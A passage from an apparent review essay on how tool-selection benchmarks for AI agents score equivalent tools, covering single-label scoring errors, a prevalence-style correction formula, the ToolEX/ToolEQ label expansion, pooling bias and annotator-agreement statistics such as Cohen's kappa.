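An equal function set applies to the whole catalogue, whereas Kamiński and colleagues attach alternatives to the individual steps of a task. They give an agent a goal to pursue on live MCP servers. If the agent succeeds, a language model uses the record of its actions to write a specification of what any successful run must achieve.

The specification consists mainly of checkpoints, which require either a successful call to any tool on a short list, sometimes with particular arguments, or a certain value in a result. In Kamiński and colleagues' worked example, the user wants to compare Apple, Microsoft and Google using current share information, quarterly earnings and a year of prices. The original agent got the prices with a tool called `download`, but the specification accepts either `download` or `get_price_history`, as long as the period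 is one year. The other required calls each have only one acceptable tool.

The specification also includes ordering constraints and forbidden actions, which a list of tools can't express. Ordering constraints apply where one step depends on another, so an agent has to find a customer's number before using it but may look up three share prices in any order. A run fails if the agent takes a forbidden action, which Kamiński and colleagues call a minefield. A tool that gets the required record and also deletes another could pass the result test, but a well-written list of forbidden actions would stop it from counting as a replacement. Agents used a forbidden tool in 75 of the 8,496 runs where one was available.

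The whole benchmark has 4,651 checkpoints that require a tool call, and 15.5% of them accept two or more tools. Most of those accept exactly two, and the longest list has twelve. The language model listed no alternative for the other 84.5%, but other tools may also work for some of them. Kamiński and colleagues checked 67 of the listed alternatives by hand and judged all of them equivalent, although they were evaluating their own work and knew what they were checking. They did not measure how many valid alternatives the lists leave out, so the true share is probably higher than 15.5%.

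The four language models that reviewed the failed checkpoints classified between 4.9% and 5.7% of them, depending on the model, as having achieved the required effect some other way. These figures give a rough idea of the omissions. Kamiński and colleagues left this kind of review out of their reported scores so that no result would depend on a model's judgment.

Human reviewers who checked one agent's results were more generous than the automatic scorer. They would have passed 230 of the 461 runs it failed, and they agreed with 95% of its passes, so the scorer is much more reliable when it passes a run than when it fails one. Missing alternatives may explain some of the extra failures, but the scorer can also be too strict about values.

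The way the benchmark runs its tests narrows the choice further. To give every agent identical conditions, it replays results recorded in the original run instead of contacting the live services, and it returns an error for any call that wasn't recorded. An agent that called `get_price_history` for the share prices would therefore get an error, even though the specification allows that tool, because the recorded run used only `download`. Agents can use any equivalent tool only in the live mode, which Kamiński and colleagues don't use for their published rankings.

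### Reading descriptions and running tools

*ETOM*'s sets are based entirely on developers' descriptions of their tools. If the description of `weather_outlook` listed five days of forecasts but the tool returned only today's weather, a language model or a careful human would still match it with `get_forecast`, and the benchmark would give full credit for choosing a tool that can't answer the question. *ETOM* avoids running the tools so that anyone can repeat the test without passwords or paid accounts, and it acknowledges that its simulation leaves out the unpredictability of real services.

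Simulated runs don't solve this problem. Castellani and colleagues have a language model simulate each tool by reading its specification and producing a plausible response. In their manual checks, the model responded correctly 94% of the time, but "correctly" means in agreement with the specification. A model simulating `weather_outlook` would invent five days of weather to match the tool's description. When a specification didn't say how a tool should respond, the model had to make something up, and this was the main cause of wrong responses to valid calls.

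Running the real tools is stronger evidence, since it can expose a false description, but how much it shows depends on the inputs. If a builder tests `get_forecast` and `weather_outlook` only on questions about tomorrow, the two will look identical, and the builder will miss their difference on day six. Tests at the limits of what each tool claims to do are more informative than many ordinary requests. Tools that change something are harder to test, because each trial actually sends the email or deletes the file unless it runs in a sandbox, an isolated copy where the action does no harm.

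Live services also change. Kamiński and colleagues repeated 246 of their recorded runs and found that only 33% of the calls that completed gave the same result as before. The rate was 90% for software development tools but 27% for weather and geography, though that figure comes from only 30 calls. Nearly all the other calls still worked but returned something different, as a weather service should on a different day. If equivalence required identical results, most of these tools would not count as equivalent even to themselves. A builder comparing two forecast tools has to run them at the same time and decide beforehand how large a temperature difference to ignore.

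The tools may also change. In Zhang and colleagues' system, agents can rewrite a tool while using it. When they started without a ready-made toolset, agents based on two of the five models edited or created tool files in over 40% of their attempts. A judgment that two such tools are equivalent applies only until one of them is edited.

Builders can test fewer tools by using descriptions to find likely candidates and then running only those, on the requests that the benchmark will contain. They would need to publish the date and inputs of these runs with the list of equivalent tools, so that others can tell when the list needs checking again.

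## What happens when only one of several valid tools is labelled

Lists of equivalent tools take work to compile and keep current, and many researchers still score against one answer. *Plan or Retrieve First?* (2026), which compares two ways of searching for tools in ToolBench, counts a tool as correct only if it appears in a single recorded solution to the request. This marks some good choices as errors, which lowers scores. It can also rank agents wrongly, because some choose the labelled tool over equally valid ones more often than others do, and so lose fewer points.

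### How the better agent can lose

Suppose model X picks a valid tool for 95% of requests, but picks the labelled one in only half of those cases. Its score is 0.95 × 0.5, or 47.5%. Model Y picks a valid tool for 80% of requests and the labelled one in 90% of those cases, so it scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. X makes a quarter as many wrong choices as Y but scores 24.5 points lower.

Y can gain this lead just by preferring the labelled tool when several would do, and training can teach it that preference. In *STUN-Bench*, Chakraborty, Trieu and Gupta (2026) trained a simple word-counting program on ToolBench's machine-written requests and their labels, after removing copies and near-copies of the test requests. The program read no tool descriptions, yet it named a labelled tool for 81.7% of the test requests, 23 points more than the best language-model system in their comparison. It must have learned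 something real about which tools suit which requests, but we can't tell from the score how much of its success came from that and how much from familiarity with the way the dataset assigns labels.

### The error formula

Let p be the true rate of wrong choices, meaning the share of requests on which the agent picks a tool outside the valid set. Let s be the share of those wrong choices that the benchmark flags as wrong, and f the share of acceptable choices that it also flags. The rate of wrong choices that the benchmark reports is then

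observed rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

The first term counts real errors and the second counts good choices marked as errors. If p is 5%, s is 1 and f is 20%, the benchmark reports an error rate of 5% + 19% = 24%, and nearly four fifths of the reported errors are good choices.

The second term matters more as agents improve, because a good agent makes far more acceptable choices than wrong ones. With f at 20%, an agent that always chose an acceptable tool would score only 80%.

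Under single-label scoring, s is 1 as long as the labels are right, because a tool that can't do the job never matches a correct label. Two outside annotators checked 50 labels for Chakraborty and colleagues and found one that named a tool that could not serve the request. Another 23 labels (46%) were incomplete, because either the labelled tool covered only part of the request or some other tool served it at least as well. The value of f also depends on which tools the agent picks, so it can differ from 46%. If 46% of requests had exactly one unlabelled alternative, and the agent chose between the two tools at random, f would be 23%.

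Because f depends on the agent's preferences as well as the labels, agents with the same true error rate can get very different scores. Models A and B in the table both choose a wrong tool on 5% of requests, but B's reported error rate is more than twice A's.

| Model | True wrong choices (p) | Acceptable choices flagged (f) | Reported wrong choices | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5% | 50% | 52.5% | 47.5% |
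| Y | 20% | 10% | 28% | 72% |
| A | 5% | 10% | 14.5% | 85.5% |
| B | 5% | 30% | 33.5% | 66.5% |

The formula can be turned round to recover p. Multiplying out the second term gives

observed rate = f + (s − f) × p

and subtracting f and dividing by (s − f) gives

p = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

For the benchmark that reports 24%, the corrected figure is (0.24 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 5%. The same calculation gives 5% for both A and B if each is corrected with its own f.

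Some comparisons are valid without any correction. If two systems have the same s and f, the gap between their reported rates is (s − f) times the true gap, so it shrinks but keeps its direction. Chakraborty and colleagues found that adding a store of past requests to a tool catalogue cut tool-selection accuracy by 25.6 points for tools that nobody had used before. When they dropped the 24 requests found to have flawed labels, the loss was still 24.8 points. This is only mildly reassuring, since another 259 requests in the same test were not reviewed and, at the same rate, over 100 of those would have flawed labels too.

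### A correction from epidemiology

The correction comes from medical screening, where a test misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones. Rogan and Gladen (1978) showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and they gave a formula to correct it. In screening, s is the test's sensitivity and 1 − f is its specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same formula to benchmarks graded by a language model.

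The formula needs good estimates of s and f, which come from a validation study in which someone establishes the truth case by case. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues show in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* how uncertain the corrected estimate can be when that study is small. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In an earlier validation study, the test had caught 208 of 221 infections and cleared 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity from only 32 uninfected people.

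The formula can also give a negative corrected rate, which is impossible, if the observed rate is lower than the estimate of f. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes a case in which one of the two error rates was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

Tool selection has the same problem. In the benchmark that reports a 24% error rate when the true rate is 5%, f, the share of acceptable choices marked wrong, is 20%. If a researcher estimates f at 15%, the corrected error rate is 10.6%, more than double the true rate. If the estimate is 25%, the corrected rate is −1.3%. Estimating f to within five percentage points would require reviewing about 250 acceptable choices.

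According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the result of that review can be reused for every model only if the grader's error rates stay the same from one model to the next. That may be roughly true when a language model grades answers, but it is a poor assumption for single-label scoring, where f largely measures how far a model's tool preferences differ from the labels. Edwards and colleagues advise estimating error rates separately for each group when the rates differ between groups, which for a tool benchmark means separately for each model.

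Another method takes less work if the labels are sound. The benchmark then flags every wrong choice, so a reviewer need only check the flagged ones. Suppose a benchmark flags 240 of 1,000 choices, and a reviewer reads a random 100 of them and finds that 21 are actually wrong. The true error rate is about 0.24 × 0.21, or 5%, give or take two points, and the reviewer doesn't have to estimate f. Kamiński and colleagues' reviewers did something similar with whole runs, rereading those the automatic scorer had failed.

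### When more tools bring more false errors

Because f rises with the number of acceptable alternatives, an agent can appear to get worse when its toolset grows, even if it never makes a bad choice. Studies of how extra tools affect agents have to rule this out.

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, took 200 test cases from BFCL and raised the average number of available functions from 2.7 to 5.6. Nine models from 2024 then scored between 1 and 7.5 points lower on the same requests. The meaning of this drop depends on whether the added functions could have answered those requests.

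Most of the added functions could not serve the original request, because the researchers designed them not to. One language model wrote a new request that was close to the original but which the original function could not fully serve. Another then wrote a function for the new request. For a question about the most points a player has scored in one NBA game, the added functions included one for career points and one for historical records. Finally, a filter removed any new function whose name, description and parameters had a similarity above 0.8 to the original's.

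These precautions don't rule out a second valid tool. The filter compares wording, so it can miss an equivalent function with a different description, and a function that returns historical NBA records may well return the single-game record. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor say that strictly equivalent functions were rare, but acknowledge that BFCL labels only one of any such pair.

One of the reported errors is arguably not an error. An agent was asked where Manchester United ranks in the Premier League, and it called a function that returns the whole league table instead of one that returns a single club's position. The agent can read the answer from the table. The second function is more direct, but a benchmark that tests only whether the tool could do the job would have to count the first as correct.

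Such cases can't account for the whole drop. Wrong function choices made up between 23% and 56% of the new failures, depending on the model, and most of the rest involved wrong arguments or the wrong number of calls. But argument scoring has the same weakness as tool scoring. When Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor reworded the requests without changing their meaning, scores fell by 7 to 17.5 points, and 70% to 90% of the errors were mismatched argument values. In one case, the benchmark accepted "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL" as the location, but not "Miami, FL". They attribute most of these failures to the scoring.

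Repantis and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 shortlists drawn from their pool of 370 BFCL functions. When the labelled function was on the list, the model chose it 93.1% of the time from lists averaging 2.2 functions, but 87.1% of the time from lists of five. They conclude that extra candidates make the choice harder, which is plausible. But their pool includes equivalent functions and they count only one as correct, so a longer list also gives the model more chances to be marked wrong for a valid choice. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from this.

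### Finding the missing answers: ToolEX and ToolEQ

A benchmark builder can add the missing answers to the labels instead of correcting scores afterwards. Zhu and colleagues built ToolEX to do this automatically. They applied it to Tool-DE, a benchmark that pairs ToolRet's requests with fuller tool documentation, and named the expanded version ToolEQ. ToolEQ covers 7,360 requests, and ToolEX processes each in three stages.

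1. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, splits the request into sub-requests, one for each labelled tool. It sees the documentation of those tools and describes each operation in similar terms, but without naming the tool. This produces 13,506 sub-requests.
2. For each sub-request, a retriever called Qwen3-Embedding-4B proposes 20 tools. GPT-4o-mini compares each one with the labelled tool and accepts it if it performs the same operation and returns what the sub-request needs. If it is unsure, it has to say no. On average 4.2 tools pass, including the labelled one.
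3. A program forms combinations by taking one accepted tool for each sub-request. Claude Sonnet 5 then checks whether each combination can complete the whole request.

ToolEX found at least one tool that could replace the labelled one for 67.9% of the sub-requests. It ended up with 39,087 valid tool combinations, an average of 5.3 per request, compared with one per request in Tool-DE.

The average of 5.3 could be too low. Since the first stage creates one sub-request per labelled tool, ToolEX finds only solutions that divide the work as the label does. For the question about tomorrow's weather in Paris, with `get_forecast` as the label, it would look for other tools that return a city's forecast and miss the pair in which one tool turns the city into coordinates and another gives the forecast for them. The limit of 20 candidates may also exclude some equivalent tools where many tools do similar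 things.

The average could equally be too high. Zhu and colleagues say the third stage rejects a combination if one tool needs an identifier or access token that the other, from a different company, can't supply. But in the prompt they print, they instruct the model to assume that such values pass between tools, and add that "you do not need to verify that explicitly". A combination that searches for hotels on one service and books on another could pass this check even though the booking would fail.

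### What the extra labels do to the scores

Zhu and colleagues measure retrievers mainly by NDCG@10 (normalized discounted cumulative gain over the top ten results), which gives a correct tool more credit the higher it ranks. If a request has one correct tool, the score is 1 if that tool ranks first, 0.63 if second, 0.5 if third, 0.29 if tenth, and 0 if lower than tenth. If a request needs several tools, the score is the sum of their credits divided by the highest possible sum.

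ToolEQ computes this score against each valid combination and keeps the highest value. If a retriever ranks `weather_outlook` first and `get_forecast` third, it scores 0.5 on a benchmark that accepts only `get_forecast` and 1 on a benchmark that accepts either.

Across eight general-purpose retrievers, the new labels raised NDCG@10 by an average of 6.5 points on a scale of 100, with increases ranging from 4.6 to 8.5. For one of the retrievers, Zhu and colleagues report increases of 5.4 points for code tools, 7.9 for web services and 9.2 for customized tools. They suggest that code repositories have more distinctive tools, while in the other two categories many providers offer the same function.

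The new labels also changed how much fine-tuning, or further training, appeared to help. Zhu and colleagues took two more retrievers, the Tool-Embed models, which their developers had fine-tuned from general-purpose models on Tool-DE data, and compared each with its original under both sets of labels. They then ran ToolEX on SkillRet, a benchmark for finding skills (written packages of instructions that an agent can load for a task), and called the expanded version SkillEq. The table gives each fine-tuned model's lead over the corresponding general-purpose model in NDCG@10 points, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

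| What the retriever looks for | Model size | Lead with single labels | Lead with expanded labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.6 | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| Tools | 4 | 7.2 | 3.8 |
| Skills | 0.6 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Skills | 8 | 24.4 | 21.0 |

For tools, between 30% and 47% of the gain from training disappears. This may be because training on single labels teaches a retriever which of several good tools the dataset prefers, which lowers its f in the error formula even if it finds no more valid tools than before. On code tools, the order of the two larger models reverses, as it did for X and Y. The fine-tuned model leads by 2.1 points under single labels and trails by 0.3 under the expanded ones.

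For skills, nearly all of the large gain remains, even though SkillEq has even more valid combinations per request, at 10.8. Incomplete labels therefore don't always inflate the benefit of training. They do when training changes which valid answers the retriever picks more than it improves the retriever's ability to find them. Zhu and colleagues suspect that skills differ because their documentation is longer and richer, which gives a retriever more to learn from, but they didn't test this.

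The figures for tools may be biased towards Qwen3 models, a caution that Zhu and colleagues do not give. Qwen3-Embedding-4B selected every candidate in the second stage of ToolEX, and it is also the general-purpose model in the larger comparison. An equivalent tool that this model ranks too low never reaches the verifier, so a competitor that finds it gets no credit. The scores are consistent with such a bias, since the three retrievers in the Qwen3 family gained between 7.5 and 8.5 points from the new labels, while the other five gained between 4.6 and 6.3. The Qwen3 models may simply be better at finding equivalents. But using Qwen3-Embedding-4B to select the candidates could explain some of the shrinkage in the fine-tuning gain, especially the fall from 7.2 to 3.8 points.

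### How search researchers handle missing labels

Researchers who evaluate search engines have worked on this problem for decades. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) recounts that people judged every document for every topic in the first test collections. Once collections grew too large for that, organizers turned to pooling, in which people judge only the top results from all the participating systems. Most measures treat an unjudged document as irrelevant, according to *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021), an overview of an evaluation of searches for COVID-19 research.

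Pooling works when the participating systems are varied enough to find nearly every relevant document. Otherwise it penalizes later systems that find relevant documents nobody judged. *Unbiased Comparative Evaluation of Ranking Functions* (2016) calls this bias well known. ToolEX in effect uses a pool with a single contributor.

Search researchers check for this bias by treating one participant as a newcomer. They delete the relevant documents that only it contributed and measure how much its score changes. The same check would suit ToolEX if several different retrievers supplied candidates. If Qwen3-Embedding-4B's score fell sharply when the tools that only it had supplied were deleted, the labels would be unfair to any retriever outside the pool.

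*Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015) lists three ways to treat unjudged documents, all with drawbacks: count them as irrelevant, remove them from the results, or report a range of possible scores. For tool selection, a range would reflect the uncertainty but would often be too wide to be useful. If nobody has reviewed the mismatches, X's share of valid choices could be from 47.5% to 100% and Y's from 72% to 100%, so either could have the higher share.

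The closest parallel to single-label tool benchmarks is MS MARCO, a large collection of questions from the Bing search engine, each with passages that might answer it. In *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021) report that 94% of MS MARCO's nearly 7,000 development questions have just one labelled passage. Labellers saw about ten passages per question and marked one that contained an answer, but they were not asked to find every answer or the best one.

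Arabzadeh and colleagues had crowdworkers compare the labelled passage with the top result from a modern search system. The two differed on 5,112 questions, and the workers preferred the system's result on 2,996 of them (59%). A system that always ranked the labelled passage first would have scored perfectly, but people would have liked its results less. Arabzadeh and colleagues call the modern system "better than perfect" and warn that the benchmark may no longer detect real improvements.

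One remedy proposed for passage retrieval is to keep a single label but make it the best known answer. Whenever a system ranks an unjudged passage first, people compare it with the currently labelled passage, and the winner becomes the new label. Doing the same for a single-label tool benchmark would add the comparison between candidates that ToolBench never had. It would still fail when two tools are equally good. If reviewers happened to prefer `get_forecast` to an equally good `weather_outlook`, an agent that chose `weather_outlook` would be marked wrong.

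ToolEX's use of a model to extend a few human labels also has a precedent in search. *One-Shot Labeling for Automatic Relevance Estimation* (2023) starts from very few human judgments and uses models to fill in the rest.

### Best-match scoring and chance

ToolEQ's scoring rule can never lower a score, because it takes the best score across a valid set that always includes the original label. Zhu and colleagues prove this and interpret the increase as credit that retrievers deserved but didn't get under the single label. That interpretation holds only if the added combinations are valid. Adding five irrelevant tools to every label would also raise scores or leave them unchanged, so the improvement in all eight retrievers is no evidence that the additions are right.

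The size of the increase is more informative, but it has to be set against what luck would achieve with the longer list of answers. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, give the formula. If a catalogue has N tools and R of them are acceptable, a random shortlist of K tools contains at least one acceptable tool with probability

1 − C(N − R, K) / C(N, K)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In their example there are 58 tools, four of which suit the task. A random shortlist of five contains at least one of the four 31% of the time, whereas it would contain one particular labelled tool only 8.6% of the time. A retriever that succeeded on 60% of requests would be seven times better than chance by the stricter rule but only about twice as good by the looser one.

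A study can mislead if it changes the set of correct answers without recalculating the success rate expected by chance, or calculates that rate from an incomplete set. Repantis and colleagues assume one correct tool per request in their experiments with BFCL, MetaTool and ToolBench. Under that assumption, a random shortlist of seven from BFCL's 370 functions has a 1.9% chance of including the correct one. If a request had three interchangeable functions, the chance of including at least one would be 5.6%.

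ToolEQ's catalogue has about 43,000 tools, so a random list would almost never succeed under either rule, and chance can't explain a gain of 6.5 points. But even when a retriever is wrong, it tends to return tools on the right subject, and a longer list of accepted answers gives those near misses more chances to count as hits.

Zhu and colleagues report that, among requests with at least one added equivalent, Qwen3-Embedding-4B placed the best-matching equivalent in its top ten 79.4% of the time and the labelled tool 76.1% of the time. For 14.5% of these requests, an equivalent made the top ten and the labelled tool didn't. A randomly chosen wrong tool made the top ten 9.2% of the time, but this comparison favours the equivalents because it sets the best of several against a single wrong tool. If a request had four wrong tools, each with an independent 9.2% chance, at least one would reach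 the top ten 32% of the time. That is still well below 79.4%, so most of the effect is probably real. A stricter control would add to each request as many rejected tools as ToolEX added equivalents, then measure how much scores rose.

Best-match scores are also optimistic because the program picks the answer to score against after the run, based on what the agent did. Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, describe AuditKIT, a software library that lets a benchmark list several valid routes through a task and scores each run against the one that fits best. They call this score "an optimistic measure" for that reason and say it isn't independent evidence that the task succeeded. AuditKIT does use the same route for every measure of a run and records which one, whereas ToolEQ chooses the best combination separately for each of its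 three measures. ToolEQ's three scores for the same list of results may therefore be based on three different answers.

### Do the replacement tools work?

The models in ToolEX saw only documentation, so their verdicts need checking. Zhu and colleagues mention partial human spot checks and describe a protocol in which two reviewers judge each sampled combination and a third settles disagreements. They don't report how many combinations passed.

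Mistakes by these models would push scores in the opposite direction from incomplete labels. Each valid tool that ToolEX adds reduces f, but each unsuitable one lets a wrong choice pass, which reduces s. Suppose an agent chooses wrongly on 20% of requests. Scoring against a single label with f at 20% would give an error rate of 36%. If an expanded set cut f to 2% but let 30% of the wrong choices through, the error rate would be 0.7 × 20% + 0.02 × 80%, or 15.6%. This is closer to the true 20%, but it understates the agent's errors.

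Zhu and colleagues tested some replacements by giving an agent 568 ToolBench tasks, first with the labelled tools and then with combinations that ToolEX had found to replace them. In all six categories, the agent's completion rate was higher with the replacements, by 3.5 to 6.5 percentage points. In a third version, a retriever trained on ToolBench chose the tools, and the completion rate was still 1.0 to 6.9 points higher with the replacements.

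This supports ToolEX less strongly than it first appears to. If the replacements were truly equivalent to the labelled tools, the agent should have done equally well with both, apart from chance. With an average of about 95 tasks per category, chance could easily produce a gap of this size in any one. It is less likely to produce gaps in the same direction in all six, which would happen once in 32 times if each category were a coin toss.

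If the difference is real, the labelled tools may be worse than their replacements. ToolBench drew the labelled tools at random, and many of the services it collected were unreliable. The replacements would then be better tools rather than equivalent ones, which weakens the argument that a single label marks the most suitable choice. Screening may also have helped the replacements, because Claude Sonnet 5 had approved each combination for the whole request, while ToolEX keeps the original label whether or not it could pass such a check. If the agent received several combinations at once, it also had spare tools to try when one failed. The verdicts on whether the agent completed each task may also contain errors.

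On any of these explanations, the labelled tools shouldn't be treated as the only correct answers. The result is weaker evidence about individual replacements, because an average can rise even if some of them fail. Zhu and colleagues claim only that many are usable in practice. A more direct test would run the labelled combination and one replacement separately on the same request, and record which worked. A request where only the replacement worked would suggest that the label needs correcting. If only the labelled tools worked, the replacement is probably not a true equivalent.

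## Why annotators disagree about the right tool

Any repair to a benchmark's labels requires someone to decide whether a tool suits a request, and two careful people can decide differently. The benchmark builder then needs to know why, because a disagreement can mean either that a label is wrong or that the request has several right answers.

### Four causes and their remedies

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
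|---|---|---|
| Mistake | One annotator misreads the date and names `current_weather` for a question about tomorrow | Correct the answer |
| Vague request | For "What's the weather like in Paris?", one annotator assumes the user means now and the other assumes tomorrow | Clarify the request |
| Different standards | One annotator accepts `my_weather` because it returns the forecast, and the other rejects it because it takes the user's location history | State the standard |
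| Tie | One annotator names `get_forecast` and the other names `weather_outlook` | Accept both |

The wrong remedy can make the labels worse. If two tools are equally good and the builder makes the annotators settle on one, the label will be arbitrary. If one annotator made a mistake and the builder accepts both tools, `current_weather` could be counted as a correct choice for a question about tomorrow's weather.

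Asking the same person the same question twice can reveal mistakes. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) had five experts grade answers from ChatInvent, an agent that chemists use at AstraZeneca. Five of the 35 questions were repeats, and on average the experts gave a repeated question the same grade 82% of the time. When an expert contradicts their own earlier grade, carelessness or wavering is a more likely explanation than a difference in standards.

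In the same study, five experts graded, among other things, whether ChatInvent stayed within its scope and used its capabilities appropriately. All five had the definition of this grade on screen while they worked, but they interpreted it differently. One expert marked 1 of 30 answers as below target, and another marked 13.

Annotators can sometimes explain their disagreements themselves. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, annotators reviewed their disagreements and sorted them into errors, subjective readings and "orthogonal" answers, which differ but are all correct. Before the review, their answers were identical on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected the errors and counted orthogonal answers as agreement, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different readings of the comment.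 An orthogonal answer is like a tie between tools, so a tool benchmark could use the same kind of review. However, annotators may be too polite to call a colleague's answer wrong.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which two annotators give the same answer. It can mislead because some answers will match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

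Po is the raw agreement. Pe is the agreement to expect if each annotator kept the same overall mix of answers but assigned them at random. Suppose two annotators judge 100 tool calls, each accepts 60 of them, and they agree on 80. By chance, both would accept 36% of the calls (0.6 × 0.6) and both would reject 16% (0.4 × 0.4), so Pe is 52%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.52) / 0.48, or 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

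Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators by counting the pairs of judgments that agree. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for software design, collects nine judgments per case, which make 36 pairs. 28 pairs agree when the judgments split eight to one, and 16 agree when they split five to four. Among the five experts who graded ChatInvent, Fleiss's kappa was 0.63 for whether an answer was complete, but between 0.12 and 0.27 for its relevance, clarity and whether the agent kept to its scope.

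Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

It works with any number of annotators, even if some skipped cases. It can also count a near miss as less serious than a complete contradiction, which is useful when the answers form a scale, such as from "definitely call the tool" to "definitely don't".

None of these statistics can be used to distinguish annotators who disagree because several tools are equally good from annotators who don't know the tools. Suppose two annotators read questions about tomorrow's weather in different cities. `get_forecast`, `weather_outlook` and `daily_weather` are equally good for every question, but each annotator must choose one. If both choose at random, they will agree about a third of the time. Chance agreement is also a third, so kappa is about 0, as it would be for two people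 who knew nothing about the tools. If they had to list every acceptable tool instead, both would list the same three each time and agree fully.

Kappa can't measure that full agreement unless the right list of tools varies between questions. If the list is always the same, the agreement expected by chance (Pe) is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. When the lists differ, the two annotators would get a kappa of 1. The mix of questions also affects kappa when annotators pick at random among tied tools. If 100 requests each had three tied tools that no other request shared, Pe would be about 0.3% and random picking would give a kappa of 0.33. A builder therefore can't work out the number of ties from kappa alone.

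High agreement doesn't show that the answers are right either. Two annotators who always named the first suitable tool on the list would agree on every request, and their labels would look certain. In *Canonical Procedural Actions*, Li, Li and Cheng (2026) had two separate runs of a language model label what agents did in 32 customer-service conversations. On a scale where 1 is complete overlap, the two sets scored 0.982. Li and colleagues warn that a misreading shared by both runs doesn't lower this score. Both runs also received tool data cut off at 110 characters, so they lacked the same information. When they merged all the labels into one, which erased every distinction between actions, the score rose to 0.986.

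### Why rare failures lower kappa

Experts can agree well on whether a run succeeded. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents act on photos and screenshots, three experts independently passed or failed the same 100 runs. They had each task's completion criteria and a record of what the agent had changed in the database. Pairs of experts agreed on 89% of runs on average, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.782. The criteria didn't require a particular sequence of tools, so the experts had no reason to disagree when different tools would have worked equally well.

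Ma and colleagues then compared two LLM judges with human verdicts on those runs. The judge that grades the agent matched the experts' majority verdict on 86% of runs, with a kappa of 0.709. The other judge grades whether the simulated user, a language model that plays the customer, behaved plausibly. Only one person labelled the simulated users. This judge agreed with that person on 77% of runs, but kappa was just 0.142.

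| | Judge passes the simulated user | Judge fails the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator passes it | 73 | 17 |
| Annotator fails it | 6 | 4 |

Ma and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the rarity of failures. The annotator passed 90 of the 100 simulated users and the judge passed 79, so chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.79 + 0.10 × 0.21, or 73.2%. The observed agreement of 77% is barely higher. A judge that passed every simulated user without reading anything would have agreed with the annotator 90% of the time, but its kappa would have been 0.

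But the rarity of failures explains only part of the low score, because the judge was also not very accurate. It caught four of the ten failures and wrongly failed 17 of the 90 good cases. If half the simulated users had failed and the judge had the same error rates, kappa would be only 0.21. Ten failures are also too few to measure the judge's detection rate precisely.

Some researchers adjust kappa when one answer dominates. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports both the adjusted and ordinary versions because most of its labels were "correct". With two possible answers, the adjusted score is 2 × Po − 1. For the judge of the simulated user it would be 0.54, which looks acceptable even though the judge missed six out of ten failures. The four counts in the table are more informative than either version of kappa.

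Serious misuse of tools may be just as rare. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), a safety evaluation of agents that use tools, four annotators labelled the same 100 groups of tasks. They agreed 98.6% of the time on whether an agent had obviously misused a tool. Chance could explain much of that agreement if misuse is that rare, since two annotators who each flagged 1% of cases at random would agree 98% of the time. The four annotators gave the same score for the riskiness of the tool calls 91.5% of the time, but for the agent's helpfulness only 49.6% of the time, so agreement on one question about a run is a poor guide to agreement on another.

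### Judging which successful run was more efficient

*RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents book rides for simulated customers, measured agreement about how agents had used their tools. Two annotators independently read 23 pairs of conversations and said which agent in each pair had been more efficient, or called it a tie. They saw the full transcripts without any counts. Both conversations in a pair completed the same task with the same number of unnecessary messages to the customer, but the agents had made different numbers of tool calls.

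The annotators gave the same answer on 18 of the 23 pairs (78.3%), with a kappa of 0.658. The sample is so small that one more disagreement would have lowered the rate by over four points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 90%. The annotators were also judging whether extra calls were wasteful, not choosing between rival tools, so the result doesn't show how often people would agree that one forecast tool is better than another.

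Han and colleagues' automatic efficiency score, which penalizes extra calls and messages, matched one annotator on 12 pairs (52.2%, kappa 0.179) and the other on 14 (60.9%, kappa 0.377). Adding the score as a third annotator lowered Krippendorff's alpha from 0.663 to 0.410, probably because the score counts every extra call the same way, while a reader can see whether the agent was checking a pickup point or repeating a failed search. However, the two annotators agreed with each other on only four to six more pairs than the score did with either of them, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

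On another 17 pairs, where the conversations did differ in unnecessary messages, the two annotators agreed every time. With so few pairs, the true agreement rate could still be as low as about 80%.

Competent people also vary in how they use tools. Three people carried out each of RideWay's 58 tasks by hand. The highest and lowest number of tool calls for a task differed by about two on average, but one task took them 16, 19 and 24 calls. A builder who recorded only one of them would have had a different idea of normal effort.

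### Deciding whether to call a tool again

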